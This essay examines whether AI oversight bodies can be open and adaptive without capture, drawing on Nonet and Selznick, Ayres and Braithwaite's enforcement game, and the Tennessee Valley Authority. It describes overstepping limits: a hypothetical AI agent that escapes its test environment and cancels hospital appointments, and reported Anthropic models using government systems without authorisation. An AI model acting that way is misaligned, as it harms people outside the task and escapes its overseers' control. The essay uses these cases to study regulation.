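# Can AI oversight bodies stay participatory and adaptive without being captured?

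## Three kinds of law and the bodies that oversee AI

AI oversight bodies are public agencies that test advanced AI models, set rules for the companies that develop them, or enforce those rules. They are new, and the technology they work on changes much faster than legislation. The United Kingdom and the United States set up their testing institutes in late 2023, and the European Union created its AI Office a few months later. These bodies also depend heavily on the companies they oversee, because the companies hold the models, employ many of the people who understand them, and are usually the first to learn when something has gone wrong.

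Proposals for AI oversight bodies often call for them to be participatory, so that the people AI affects have a say in the rules, and adaptive, so that officials can change a rule that has stopped working. But an agency that listens to outsiders will hear most from those with the most staff and money, and if it can easily change its rules, it can also change them under pressure.

In *Law and Society in Transition* (1978), Philippe Nonet and Philip Selznick sorted legal institutions into three types: repressive, autonomous and responsive law. They favoured responsive law, which follows purposes and lets affected people take part. But they warned that openness can cause an institution to lose its integrity, meaning its ability to keep to its own purposes and standards under outside pressure.

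### Repressive, autonomous and responsive law

Repressive law is a tool those in power use to keep order, with few limits on official discretion. Officials justify their acts as defending society or the national interest, and they impose detailed rules on the public that hardly bind officials. In *Law, Legitimacy, and Symbols*, a review of Nonet and Selznick's book, Feeley (1979) points out that they did not equate repressive law with naked force. Its appeal is moral and comes from the premise that only firm coercion can keep a society safe and decent. Citizens take part by complying, and officials treat criticism as disloyalty.

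Autonomous law is close to what most people mean by the rule of law. Its purpose is to restrain repression. Courts and officials keep law separate from politics, follow set procedures, and answer to the same rules as everyone else. People accept their decisions because they are regular and fair. Anyone who objects to a rule must use established channels, and disobedience is tolerable only as a way to challenge a statute's validity.

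Under responsive law, officials answer for the aims of the law as well as its wording. They may revise a rule that defeats its purpose, and they look for alternatives to coercion, such as incentives. When people break a rule, officials weigh the harm done and consider whether the rule has lost its legitimacy. For Nonet and Selznick, the purpose of responsive law is "competence", an institution's ability to achieve what it exists to achieve.

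*法の三類型* ("Three types of law"), a textbook supplement from the Japanese publisher Yuhikaku, reproduces the two authors' own comparison of the types. Five rows of the comparison bear directly on how an agency works.

| | Repressive law | Autonomous law | Responsive law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Order | Legitimation | Competence |
| Source of legitimacy | Defence of society, national interest | Fair procedure | Substantive justice |
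| Discretion | Everywhere, and opportunistic | Narrow; rules confine it | Wider, but officials must explain it by the law's purpose |
| Place of politics | Law is subordinate to power politics | Law is independent of politics; separation of powers | Legal and political aims merge; powers blend |
| Participation | Submissive compliance | Access through set procedures only | Broader access, as legal and social advocacy merge |

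Repressive and responsive law both bring legal decisions close to politics, and both give officials a good deal of discretion. They differ in whether an official has to justify a decision by a public purpose, and whether the people it affects can contest it. An agency that loosens its rules may therefore end up closer to either type, and the early steps could look much the same from the outside.

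These are ideal types, deliberately pure descriptions that help an observer understand messier real institutions. Nonet and Selznick expected any actual institution to have a "mixed" character, even if its general posture came closer to one type than to the others. A single regulator might consult the public on its guidance, impose fines under strict procedure, and withhold a report on national security grounds.

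### The passage from autonomous to responsive law

Nonet and Selznick also claimed that law tends to develop from one type into the next. Taekema (2019), in *Two Realist Idealists Theorizing the Rule of Law*, says they attributed this to an internal dynamic. People first need order and get it by force. They then want protection from that force, which autonomous law provides. The move from autonomous to responsive law takes a few more steps, which an invented case about fire doors can illustrate.

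Autonomous law protects officials as well as citizens. A fire inspector who must check that every stairwell door is 45 millimetres thick cannot easily favour a friend, and nobody can blame her for a decision that follows the rule. But her superiors come to judge her by how many doors she measures, and she rejects a thinner door of a newer material that would hold back a fire for longer. Legislators wrote the rule to save lives, but the inspectorate now treats it as an end in itself, which Nonet and Selznick called legalism.

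The builder who wanted the thinner door can appeal, because autonomous law has given him a tribunal and a right to reasons. His lawyer cannot win on the rule's wording, so he argues from its purpose. Once the tribunal has accepted one such argument, it will have to hear others. American jurists had pressed for this kind of reasoning since early in the twentieth century. Roscoe Pound wanted legal institutions to take fuller account of the social facts behind their cases, and Jerome Frank wrote that the legal realists hoped to make law "more responsive to social needs". In Feeley's summary, principles replace rigid rules. A principle gives officials a goal and leaves them room to debate the particular case.

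More people can also contribute usefully when the argument is about a rule's purpose rather than its wording. It takes a lawyer to decide whether a door satisfies the wording, but tenants know which doors their neighbours prop open. Tenants' associations, firefighters and door manufacturers start pushing to be heard, and they offer partly legal argument and partly ordinary political advocacy.

After that, the inspectorate can hardly avoid asking whether the rule works. If it is accountable for deaths in fires, it has to collect figures on fires, compare buildings, and rewrite the rule when results are poor. Its staff need more discretion to do this and must explain each use of it to the public, which brings the inspectorate close to responsive law.

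Feeley found the developmental story unconvincing, with good reason. Little in the book shows that the types appear in any fixed order. Nonet and Selznick themselves conceded that a model of this sort can suggest a direction of change but cannot predict what will happen, and they thought autonomous law unstable enough to slide back into repression. Feeley could not tell whether they meant the whole of Western history or American law since the Vietnam War. They drew most of their examples from Anglo-American law, apparently with judges' decisions in mind, and the word "legislation" does not appear in the index. This is a problem for applying the theory to agencies governed by statute and executive order. They also paid little attention to social and political forces outside the law.

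Feeley suggested a simpler reading, in which the three types coexist in permanent tension in every legal system. That reading is enough for judging AI agencies and requires much less evidence. It also fits a correction by the legal theorist Martin Krygier, whom Taekema discusses, that autonomous and responsive law are not separate stages, because responsive law needs a working framework of autonomous law underneath it. Gunther Teubner's *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* (1983) proposed a further type, reflexive law, which shapes how organisations govern themselves and leaves the results to them.

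Feeley also criticizes Nonet and Selznick for not separating what legal institutions do from how they present it. Feeley's example is the United States Supreme Court of the early twentieth century, whose judges wrote opinions in a mechanical, rule-bound style while, in the view of many constitutional lawyers, they bent precedent to reach conservative results. A reader who went by style would call that court autonomous. This criticism matters in practice because the same mistake is easy to make with a modern agency that publishes consultations and holds stakeholder meetings. Those activities show how the agency presents itself. To learn who influenced its decisions, one has to compare what people asked for with what the agency then did.

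### One reporting duty, written three ways

In a hypothetical example, a law requires AI developers to report serious incidents to the government. One developer, Larkfield, has such an incident when its AI agent leaves its environment during a test, logs in to a hospital's booking system and cancels two hundred appointments. Hospital staff restore them the next day, and no patient is harmed.

A government that worked by repressive law might simply require developers to report immediately any event that threatens public security, and let the minister decide afterwards which events qualify. Inspectors could demand any document, the minister would set the penalty, and Larkfield could not appeal. The company could not know in advance whether two hundred cancelled appointments count, and it may suspect that a competitor on better terms with the minister would get a phone call instead of a fine.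 Frightened companies would probably report quickly and often, so the government might learn a lot, but the hospital and its patients would learn only what the minister chose to tell them.

Under autonomous law, the statute defines its terms. It might define a serious incident as a death, financial damage above one million pounds, or entry into another organisation's computer system by defeating a security control. The developer has 72 hours to file a standard form, fines follow a published scale, and a court hears appeals. Every company is treated the same way. Suppose Larkfield's agent defeated no security control because it found a valid password in a public file. Larkfield's lawyers correctly conclude that the company has nothing to report, and the agency cannot act on similar cases until the legislature amends the definition. Meanwhile, another developer submits four hundred forms about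 trivial log-ins, and the agency rates its compliance as excellent.

A responsive version starts from the purpose of letting the government and the people at risk learn of dangerous AI behaviour early enough to stop it happening again. An incident is serious if knowing about it would serve that purpose. The agency publishes examples and revises them each year after hearing from hospitals, patients' groups, independent researchers and developers. Larkfield has to report the stray password because other companies should know about incidents like it. The agency may waive the fine if Larkfield discloses promptly and fixes the fault, but the agency must publish its reasons. After a year, it checks whether similar incidents have become rarer.

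This version catches the case that the fixed definition missed, but it is also easier to manipulate. Larkfield can afford to send three engineers to every annual revision, while the hospital may send someone once. An official with the power to waive fines for good reasons can also misuse that power.

In October 2026, the White House demanded incident reports from AI companies. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the government that its models had made unauthorised use of government and other systems. According to a State Department official, one model had submitted twenty visa applications through a public web form. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, replied that all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. They called the process "not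 optional" and a matter of national security, but did not say how they would enforce it or what the penalties would be.

The demand resembles the repressive version of the Larkfield rule in its justification, its open-ended wording and the latitude it leaves to officials. But the task force names no penalty, so it has little to coerce anyone with. Its leaders also insisted on full transparency towards the public and help for any Americans who had suffered harm, both of which a responsive regulator would also want. Nonet and Selznick would have expected this mixture of repressive and responsive features.

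### Capture, politicization and procedural safeguards

Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence turns regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's own. It can happen without bribery. In the Larkfield case, developers might submit a series of reasonable-sounding comments that gradually persuade the agency to narrow its list of examples until hardly anything needs reporting. But not all industry influence is capture. Developers know their systems well, and an agency that adopts a company's suggestion because it makes the rule work better is doing its job. To show capture, a critic has to show both that industry pressure changed the outcome and that the change served the industry at the public's expense.

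Politicization is the use of an oversight body for the ends of the government of the day, against the body's legal or scientific purpose. A minister politicizes the agency by ordering it to withhold the Larkfield report until after an election, or to investigate only companies whose executives have criticised the government. Elected governments are entitled to change policy. A parliament that repeals the reporting duty by an open vote does not politicize the agency, because it changes the law rather than using the agency for something the law forbids.

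Politicization comes from government and capture comes from industry, and their effects can be opposite. A politicized agency may badly hurt companies, while a captured one may resist ministers who want tougher rules. Both can also occur together, when a government that is friendly to an industry tones down findings that would embarrass it.

Procedural safeguards limit arbitrary decisions through duties such as public notice, stated reasons, equal treatment and court review. They come from autonomous law. Selznick defined legality as the progressive reduction of arbitrariness, and Taekema, building on Krygier, distinguishes three kinds of arbitrary power: power that is whimsical, power that is unruly, and power whose holders ignore the interests of those subject to it. Taekema's respective remedies are reasoned justification, predictability and participation. In the Larkfield case, an agency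 that has to publish its reasons for waiving a fine would have to invent an excuse to act on a whim. Published criteria let other developers predict how the agency will treat them, and a right to comment lets the hospital raise its interests with the agency.

An agency can follow every safeguard and still be captured or politicized, because safeguards govern how officials decide, not whose ends the decision serves. If developers supply nearly all the evidence, the agency can give notice, hear everyone, write careful reasons, and still reach the answer the developers prefer. The safeguards still help because they leave a record that a court, a journalist or a rival expert can check.

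### The three bodies

Two of the three main bodies are AI safety institutes, government organizations that test advanced AI models but usually cannot forbid their release. The third, the AI Office in Brussels, is a regulator.

**The US testing centre.** The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 brought the phrase "Super Intelligence" into federal usage, according to *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a page that NASA has since revised. By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

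The centre still formally belongs to the Commerce Department, and the head of NIST is also its acting director, but it is less clear who directs it in practice. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cites two former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre.

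The centre cannot compel a developer to do anything. Its own description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, refers to voluntary agreements with developers and voluntary standards, and calls the centre industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. A June 2026 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

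**The UK AI Security Institute.** The British government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle (2025), then science secretary, announced the present name in February 2025 and told a parliamentary committee that it better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The institute answers to ministers. Its website, where de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) appears, still places it within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that Burnham merged that department with the business department in July 2026. The centre of government also takes an interest in the institute, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed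 Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced its new vice-chair in September.

The institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart but no more legal power. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) observes that it cannot oblige companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to models before release nor action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. The gaps it listed include the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to restrict or halt deployment. In Britain, Larkfield would have no duty to report its hospital incident to the institute.

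**The EU AI Office.** The European Commission created the AI Office by a decision of January 2024. The Office has no separate legal existence. It is part of the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, through which it answers to the Commission's leadership. Its powers come from the AI Act, which the Union adopted in 2024. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay. The Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company can challenge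 a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

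## The case for open and adaptive oversight

The European Union adopted the AI Act about two years before it could fine developers of general-purpose models under it. That delay is normal for legislation, but AI models changed a great deal in the meantime. Advocates of open and adaptive oversight conclude that a regulator should keep to the purpose behind its rules but revise the rules often. They also want it to involve the people the rules affect, who know things the regulator does not. Some advocates add that participation can protect against capture, even though it seems to make capture easier.

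### Rules and the pace of AI

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures AI progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks at which the model has a 50 per cent success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software.

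Suppose an agency takes 18 months to draft a rule, consult on it and bring it into force. In that time the horizon would double five times, a 32-fold increase. The best public models had reached about 27 hours by November 2026. If the trend continued, an agency that started then would write its tests for models that could do three or four days' work, but models could do about five months' work by the time the rule took effect.

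The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task, and the doubling time always moved by less than 10 per cent. Even with a 10 per cent error, growth over 18 months would be between 23-fold and 47-fold. The horizons themselves are less reliable, because they could be 2.3 times too long or too short if there is a systematic error in the human times.

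A horizon 32 times as long does not make a model 32 times as capable or as dangerous. Models do worse on tasks that need judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. But even if the doubling time in real work were twice METR's figure, the horizon would grow more than fivefold while the agency finished its rule.

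How much the pace of AI development matters depends on what a rule contains. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents works as well for a model that can do five months' work as for one that can do an hour's. Lists of tests, capability thresholds and definitions that assume a particular kind of accident go out of date quickly. One such definition let Larkfield keep quiet about the stray password. The pace of development is a reason to revise this technical content often, but not to keep changing a company's right of appeal or an agency's duty to explain itself.

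Even yearly revision would leave a gap, since at METR's rate the horizon grows about tenfold in twelve months. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes that legislators write the revisions in advance. They would pass laws now that take effect only if a stated condition occurs (a trigger), or that tighten step by step as models improve (a sliding scale). For example, limits on children's access to AI would begin automatically if research showed that it harmed their education, while public funding for AI in education would increase if research showed that it helped.

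Skladany, who teaches law at Penn State, observes that lawmakers "often do not know when to regulate new technologies". If they act too early, they may discourage discovery. If they wait, the technology may already be doing harm and have produced "a new cadre of billionaires ready to capture future regulatory processes". Companies would also benefit from knowing beforehand which rules follow from which developments. Several developers have voluntarily pledged to adopt particular safety measures if a model gains a particular capability. Skladany considers these pledges insufficient because they do not cover every company, carry no penalties, and leave each company to decide what is safe enough.

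Triggers should appeal to anyone worried about capture because they leave officials little discretion for a company to lobby over once the law has passed. But a trigger needs a reliable measurement. If a measured horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, a rule tied to it would start about four months early or late. Another limit is that legislators can write triggers only for developments they foresee, and few would have foreseen an agent that finds a hospital's password in a public file. In cases like that, an official has to hear about what happened and be able to revise the rule in light of its purpose.

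### What companies, workers and users know

Much of the evidence a regulator needs stays inside the companies it regulates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A regulator that kept its distance would see less than METR did, unless it had the legal power to demand documents. Companies can also warn officials that a rule will have side effects. In a law review article on capture, Reiss (2012) argues that critics should stop name-calling and find out when a close relationship between industry and regulator serves the public.

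The people affected by a system have facts that neither the company nor the regulator has. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives an example from nursing homes, in which an inspector, the owner and a residents' council agree on a new system to stop food arriving cold. The inspector will not be back for a year, but the residents eat the food every day, so they are the first to know whether the system works. Similarly, hospital staff in the Larkfield case could see that two hundred appointments had disappeared, whatever the developer's own logs showed.

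Workers can also find dangers that the rules do not cover. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on Joseph Rees's study of an American programme in which committees of managers and workers handled routine safety problems. The programme's designers estimated that enforcing the official regulations could prevent only 40 to 60 per cent of injuries that led to lost working time. The committees could deal with other hazards too, because in easy cases nobody asked whether a regulation required the repair. A worker raised a problem, someone suggested a solution, and the committee usually adopted it. AI regulators could get similar help from developers' staff and from independent researchers who find faults that a company's tests have missed.

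Participation may also make people more willing to accept and carry out a decision. A company safety officer told Rees that employees had seen safety as the company's responsibility until they became involved in inspections. Ayres and Braithwaite add that each participant can defend a joint decision to its own members in its own terms. A union might tell workers that a new procedure will prevent injuries, while an industry association tells employers that it will avoid stoppages. A government that decides alone needs a justification that satisfies both groups.

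There is also a democratic reason for open oversight of AI. *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, an older Knight Institute essay, treats AI systems as vehicles of public policy because they "alter the distribution of resources and respect". It warns that without a workable plan for democratic regulation, the likely result would be "governance through private, corporate instruments", such as Facebook's self-created "Supreme Court" for content decisions. The essay deliberately defines AI loosely, since a precise technical definition would soon be out of date.

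The argument that participants contribute useful knowledge is stronger than the argument that participation makes people accept the rules. Residents clearly know whether their food is cold, but it is harder to show that people who take part will accept a rule they argued against. Rees's workers mostly dealt with problems on which everyone agreed. When serious disputes arose, managers fell back on the letter of the regulations and sometimes simply announced what these required.

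### Responsive regulation and the enforcement game

Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, wanted regulators to benefit from cooperation without being captured. They took flexibility, attention to purpose and citizen participation from Nonet and Selznick but, like Feeley, doubted that law evolves through stages. Parker (2008), in *The Pluralization of Regulation*, calls their theory probably the most famous example of the responsive ideal in business regulation.

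Its best-known element is the enforcement pyramid. An agency begins with persuasion, moves to penalties if the firm does not respond, and withdraws the firm's licence as a last resort. Most cases should end in the early stages, because firms know the agency can escalate. Agencies can "speak more softly when they are perceived as carrying big sticks". By this reasoning, the EU AI Office, which can impose fines and order recalls, is better placed to cooperate with firms than the British institute.

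*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) shows why a firm and an agency might cooperate without altruism. In its example, a factory can cut sulphur pollution cheaply with a new technique that does not strictly comply with the regulations. If the agency accepts this, both gain. But the factory may use the agency's flexibility to do very little, and the agency may let the factory install the new technique and then demand the legally required equipment as well.

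This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by exploiting the other, but both do worse if both exploit than if neither does. The illustrative payoffs below list the firm's result first and the agency's second. The agency's payoff represents the public benefit, excluding the firm's profits.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies with the rule's purpose | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
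| Firm evades | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the agency is flexible, the firm gets 5 by evading and 3 by complying. If the agency is strict, the firm gets 1 by evading and 0 by complying. The firm therefore does better by evading in both cases. The agency faces the same payoffs, so it always does better by being strict. If they meet only once, each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if the firm had complied and the agency had been flexible.

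Repeated dealings can change this. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of payoff next year. A firm that always complies with a flexible agency receives 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Suppose the agency responds to any evasion by enforcing strictly for ever. An evading firm then gets 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Compliance is at least as good when

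3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. The agency faces the same payoffs, so this condition also keeps it from exploiting a compliant firm.

Ayres and Braithwaite prefer a more forgiving strategy called tit-for-tat, in which the agency punishes a firm only until it complies again. Under this strategy, a firm that evades for one year collects 5. It collects 0 the next year, when it complies but the agency still punishes it, and 3 a year from then on. Steady compliance would have earned it 3 + 3δ over the first two years. This is at least 5 only if δ is two-thirds or more, so forgiveness works only with a more patient firm. Ayres and Braithwaite's earlier article, *Tripartism* (1991), gives the general form of both conditions.

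The discount factor also includes the chance that the two sides will meet again. Suppose a firm values next year's money at 95 per cent of this year's and thinks the agency has a 60 per cent chance of still existing with the same powers. Its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57. That is high enough to sustain cooperation under permanent retaliation but too low under tit-for-tat. Frequent reorganisation makes a regulator's future harder to count on, and the American testing centre has had three names in three years.

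### How closeness leads to capture

The conditions that encourage cooperation also make capture easier. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found that agencies tended to be more cooperative when they dealt with few companies in one industry, sent the same inspectors each time, and recruited many inspectors from that industry. These conditions let officials and managers build trust, but also give them time to learn whether the other side would keep a corrupt bargain. AI oversight comes close to this pattern because there are only a handful of leading developers to oversee and recruit from. An agency can reduce the risk of capture by rotating its staff or narrowing their discretion, but then it loses much of the cooperation.

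Ayres and Braithwaite add capture to the game by having the agency give weight α to the firm's payoff and 1 − α to the public's. If the agency ignores an evasion, the firm gets 5 and the public gets 0, so the agency values the result at 5α. If it punishes the evasion, both get 1, so the agency values the result at 1. The agency therefore prefers to ignore evasion once the firm's payoff carries more than a fifth of the weight in its decisions (α > 0.2).

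Some sympathy for the firm can be useful, because it discourages the agency from making extra demands on a firm that already complies. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture", although it benefits the public and so falls outside the usual meaning of capture. With the payoffs above, the agency values exploiting a compliant firm at 5(1 − α), which drops below the cooperative payoff of 3 only when α is above 0.4. The agency stops punishing evasion at a much lower α. Other payoffs can reverse this order, but an agency that gets closer to a company cannot assume it will become reasonable before it becomes weak.

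### What a third party changes

Their solution is tripartism, which brings a public-interest group into the dealings between the regulator and the firm. The group receives all the information the regulator has, takes part in their negotiations, and has the same legal standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute. In the Larkfield case, a patients' organisation would read the incident report, attend the meeting about waiving the fine, and be able to go to court if the agency let the company off without good reason.

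Legal standing changes the firm's calculation most directly. In the two-player game, a firm that has captured the agency can evade and keep its payoff of 5, which is 2 a year more than it gets from honest cooperation. If the lobbying that keeps the agency tolerant costs 1.5 a year, capture is profitable. But if the group can bring the case itself, the firm has to win over the group as well. If that also costs 1.5 a year, the total rises to 3 and capture is no longer profitable. Each additional group raises the cost further, and some activists may refuse any offer.

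The information makes the group less combative. A group that cannot tell whether a firm is complying does best by always demanding strict enforcement, which has a payoff of 5 against a compliant firm and 1 against an evader, compared with 3 and 0 respectively for restraint. A group that can see what the firm is doing has a reason to reward good conduct. The seat at the table prevents a company from investing in a plan it has agreed with the regulator and then having to start again because the group finds out and objects.

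There are practical obstacles to doing this in AI. A patients' group with full access could learn how to attack a hospital's systems, or receive a developer's trade secrets. Anthropic redacted much of what METR wanted to publish, even though METR has far more technical expertise than most such groups. Ayres and Braithwaite also designed tripartism for enforcing rules that legislators or agencies had already settled, and thought writing rules would require a broader set of participants, but most AI oversight bodies are still working out their rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried three-way negotiations over standards, and *Tripartism* reports that these were generally popular but were criticized as a closed shop.

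### Who watches the third party

A company can capture a public-interest group too, and the group may not represent the people it speaks for. Its leaders may want a political career, or may pass up a quiet agreement that would help their members in favor of a public fight that brings in donations. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite's book, argues that they underestimated the subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals were therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare.

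The two authors expected the problem and rejected adding another guardian to watch the group, because someone would then have to watch that guardian too. They wanted the group's position to be contestable, so that rival groups could compete to take it over. All members could see the information their leaders acted on, and could vote out leaders who betrayed them. The government would give the role only to democratically organised groups, and could withdraw it from a group that was losing public support. Most people would ignore the process most of the time, but a few would read the reports and raise the alarm.

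Braithwaite had seen something like this work as head of the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations. The federation could sit on only about fifty standards committees at a time. For some others, it declined a seat but asked for drafts and minutes, so that those committees knew it might still step in.

Ayres and Braithwaite answered the worry about zealotry by arguing that exclusion causes much of it. Groups with no influence over results can offer their members only symbolic victories, whereas powerful trade unions in Australia and Sweden usually preferred negotiated gains. One study of workplace safety in 34 American states seemed to contradict them, since it found that enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved. But the researcher measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, which is very different from taking part in decisions, and poor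 enforcement may have caused the complaints.

This reply deals better with corrupt or extreme groups than with weak ones, though the authors' own evidence suggested that weakness was the larger problem. They wrote that tripartism would fail where the weaker party had "no power base and no information base", and they wanted governments to fund advisers and lawyers for such groups. For committees that write technical standards, they hoped only that consumer groups could become "credible watchdogs". They presented their case as theoretical and called for trials.

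Factory workers share a workplace and can elect a safety representative, but people whose appointments an AI agent might cancel do not know they are affected until it happens. Expert organisations could partly fill this gap in representation. METR provides technical assistance to the EU AI Office and has assessed risks with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. These companies also supply the access and computing credits that METR uses, so it depends on the firms it would have to confront. It is also a research organisation, without patient or worker members who could replace its leaders if they became too close to the companies.

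## The case for openness only on a base of legal safeguards

Ayres and Braithwaite hoped to prevent capture by giving a public-interest group a place beside the regulator and the firm. Nonet and Selznick also favoured participation, but they worried about the regulator itself. An agency weakly committed to its purposes can give way to a patients' group as easily as to a developer, so each new participant adds another source of pressure. Martin Krygier concludes from their work that loosening rules is safe only where legal institutions are already strong enough to limit what such pressure can achieve.

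### Integrity, rigidity and opportunism

Autonomous law protects an agency's integrity by limiting what its officials may consider. The fire inspector, for example, could only measure doors. Once she may ask whether a door serves the rule's purpose, she has to listen to manufacturers, including some who sell bad doors.

Selznick returned to this difficulty in *The Moral Commonwealth* (1992). In a passage quoted in Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics* (2005), he describes the challenge as "to maintain institutional integrity while taking into account new problems" and new demands. An agency can fail through rigidity, by keeping a practice that no longer serves its purpose, or through opportunism, by giving up the purpose whenever that is convenient.

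Nonet and Selznick thought rigid rule-following and giving in to pressure had the same cause: officials had lost sight of the purpose behind their rules. On this view, a moderate amount of flexibility is not enough to fix the problem. Officials who know only the rule cannot tell which parts of it matter, so when they can no longer resist pressure, they concede whatever will end the dispute. Suppose developers campaign against the form for reporting AI incidents. An agency that has only ever checked whether forms are complete might drop a useful question about stray passwords because developers complain about it most, and keep twelve others whose answers nobody reads.

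A purpose therefore has to be specific enough to give officials grounds both for changing a rule and for refusing to change it. Pichlak (2020), in *Ideał legalności w koncepcji prawa Philipa Selznicka* ("The ideal of legality in Philip Selznick's theory of law"), cites Selznick's warning that opportunism and utopian thinking are closely linked, because lofty ideals can provide cover for wholly self-interested decisions. An agency whose purpose is "safe and beneficial AI" can defend almost any treatment of Larkfield, since a fine would promote safety and a waiver would promote the benefits. If its purpose were the narrower one of learning about dangerous AI behaviour early enough to stop it happening again, the agency would plainly have failed if it let Larkfield keep quiet about the password.

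Some of Selznick's followers are more optimistic about combining stability with change. In *Dynamic Conservatism*, Ansell, Boin and Farjoun (2015) argue that strong institutions can reform themselves before a crisis to protect their character, contrary to the common view that such institutions are sluggish. They see experimentation as one way to do this. An AI agency might, for example, test a broader definition of an incident with a few developers before applying it to everyone.

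But it takes time to become a strong institution, and few organisations manage it. In *Guardians of Public Value*, Boin, Fahy and 't Hart (2020) introduce studies of twelve that did, including the BBC and the physics laboratory CERN. They point out that most public organisations are short-lived, many lasting less than a decade, and that only a handful of the survivors meet Selznick's criteria: a distinct identity and competence, a strong reputation, and a capacity to adapt. They chose their cases because these had succeeded, so the book cannot show how many other organisations tried similar reforms and failed. The AI oversight bodies are only about three years old, so what the BBC could safely do after decades of public trust is weak evidence of what they can do now.

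### Cooptation in the Tennessee Valley

Selznick studied what openness can do to a young agency almost thirty years before he and Nonet wrote their book. His *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is about the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress created in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity, make fertiliser and develop a poor farming region that reached into seven southern states. Private power companies fought it in court, and as a federal agency new to the region, it needed local allies. Its leaders promised "grass roots" democracy, meaning they would work through the valley's existing institutions instead of running everything from Washington.

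In farming, those institutions were the land-grant colleges, which taught agriculture, and their extension services, whose agents in each county advised farmers. The TVA supplied phosphate fertiliser and money, and the colleges ran the programme. County agents worked with local farmers' associations to set up demonstration farms, where neighbours could see what the fertiliser did.

Selznick did his fieldwork in 1942 and 1943. He found what he called cooptation, in which an organisation brings outside groups into its decisions to win their support, at the risk that they change its aims. In formal cooptation, the organisation gives people a visible role and some of the work but keeps the power. The farmers' associations had this kind of role, mainly helping to administer a programme that others had designed. In informal cooptation, the organisation shares real power with a group strong enough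 to threaten it, usually without announcing it. The colleges had this kind of power, and through them so did the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mostly represented better-off farmers and had close ties to the county agents.

The colleges also had influence inside the TVA. Harcourt Morgan, one of its three directors, had been president of the University of Tennessee and took charge of agriculture. Many of his agricultural staff came from the colleges and sided with them in the TVA's internal disputes, including some that had little to do with fertiliser.

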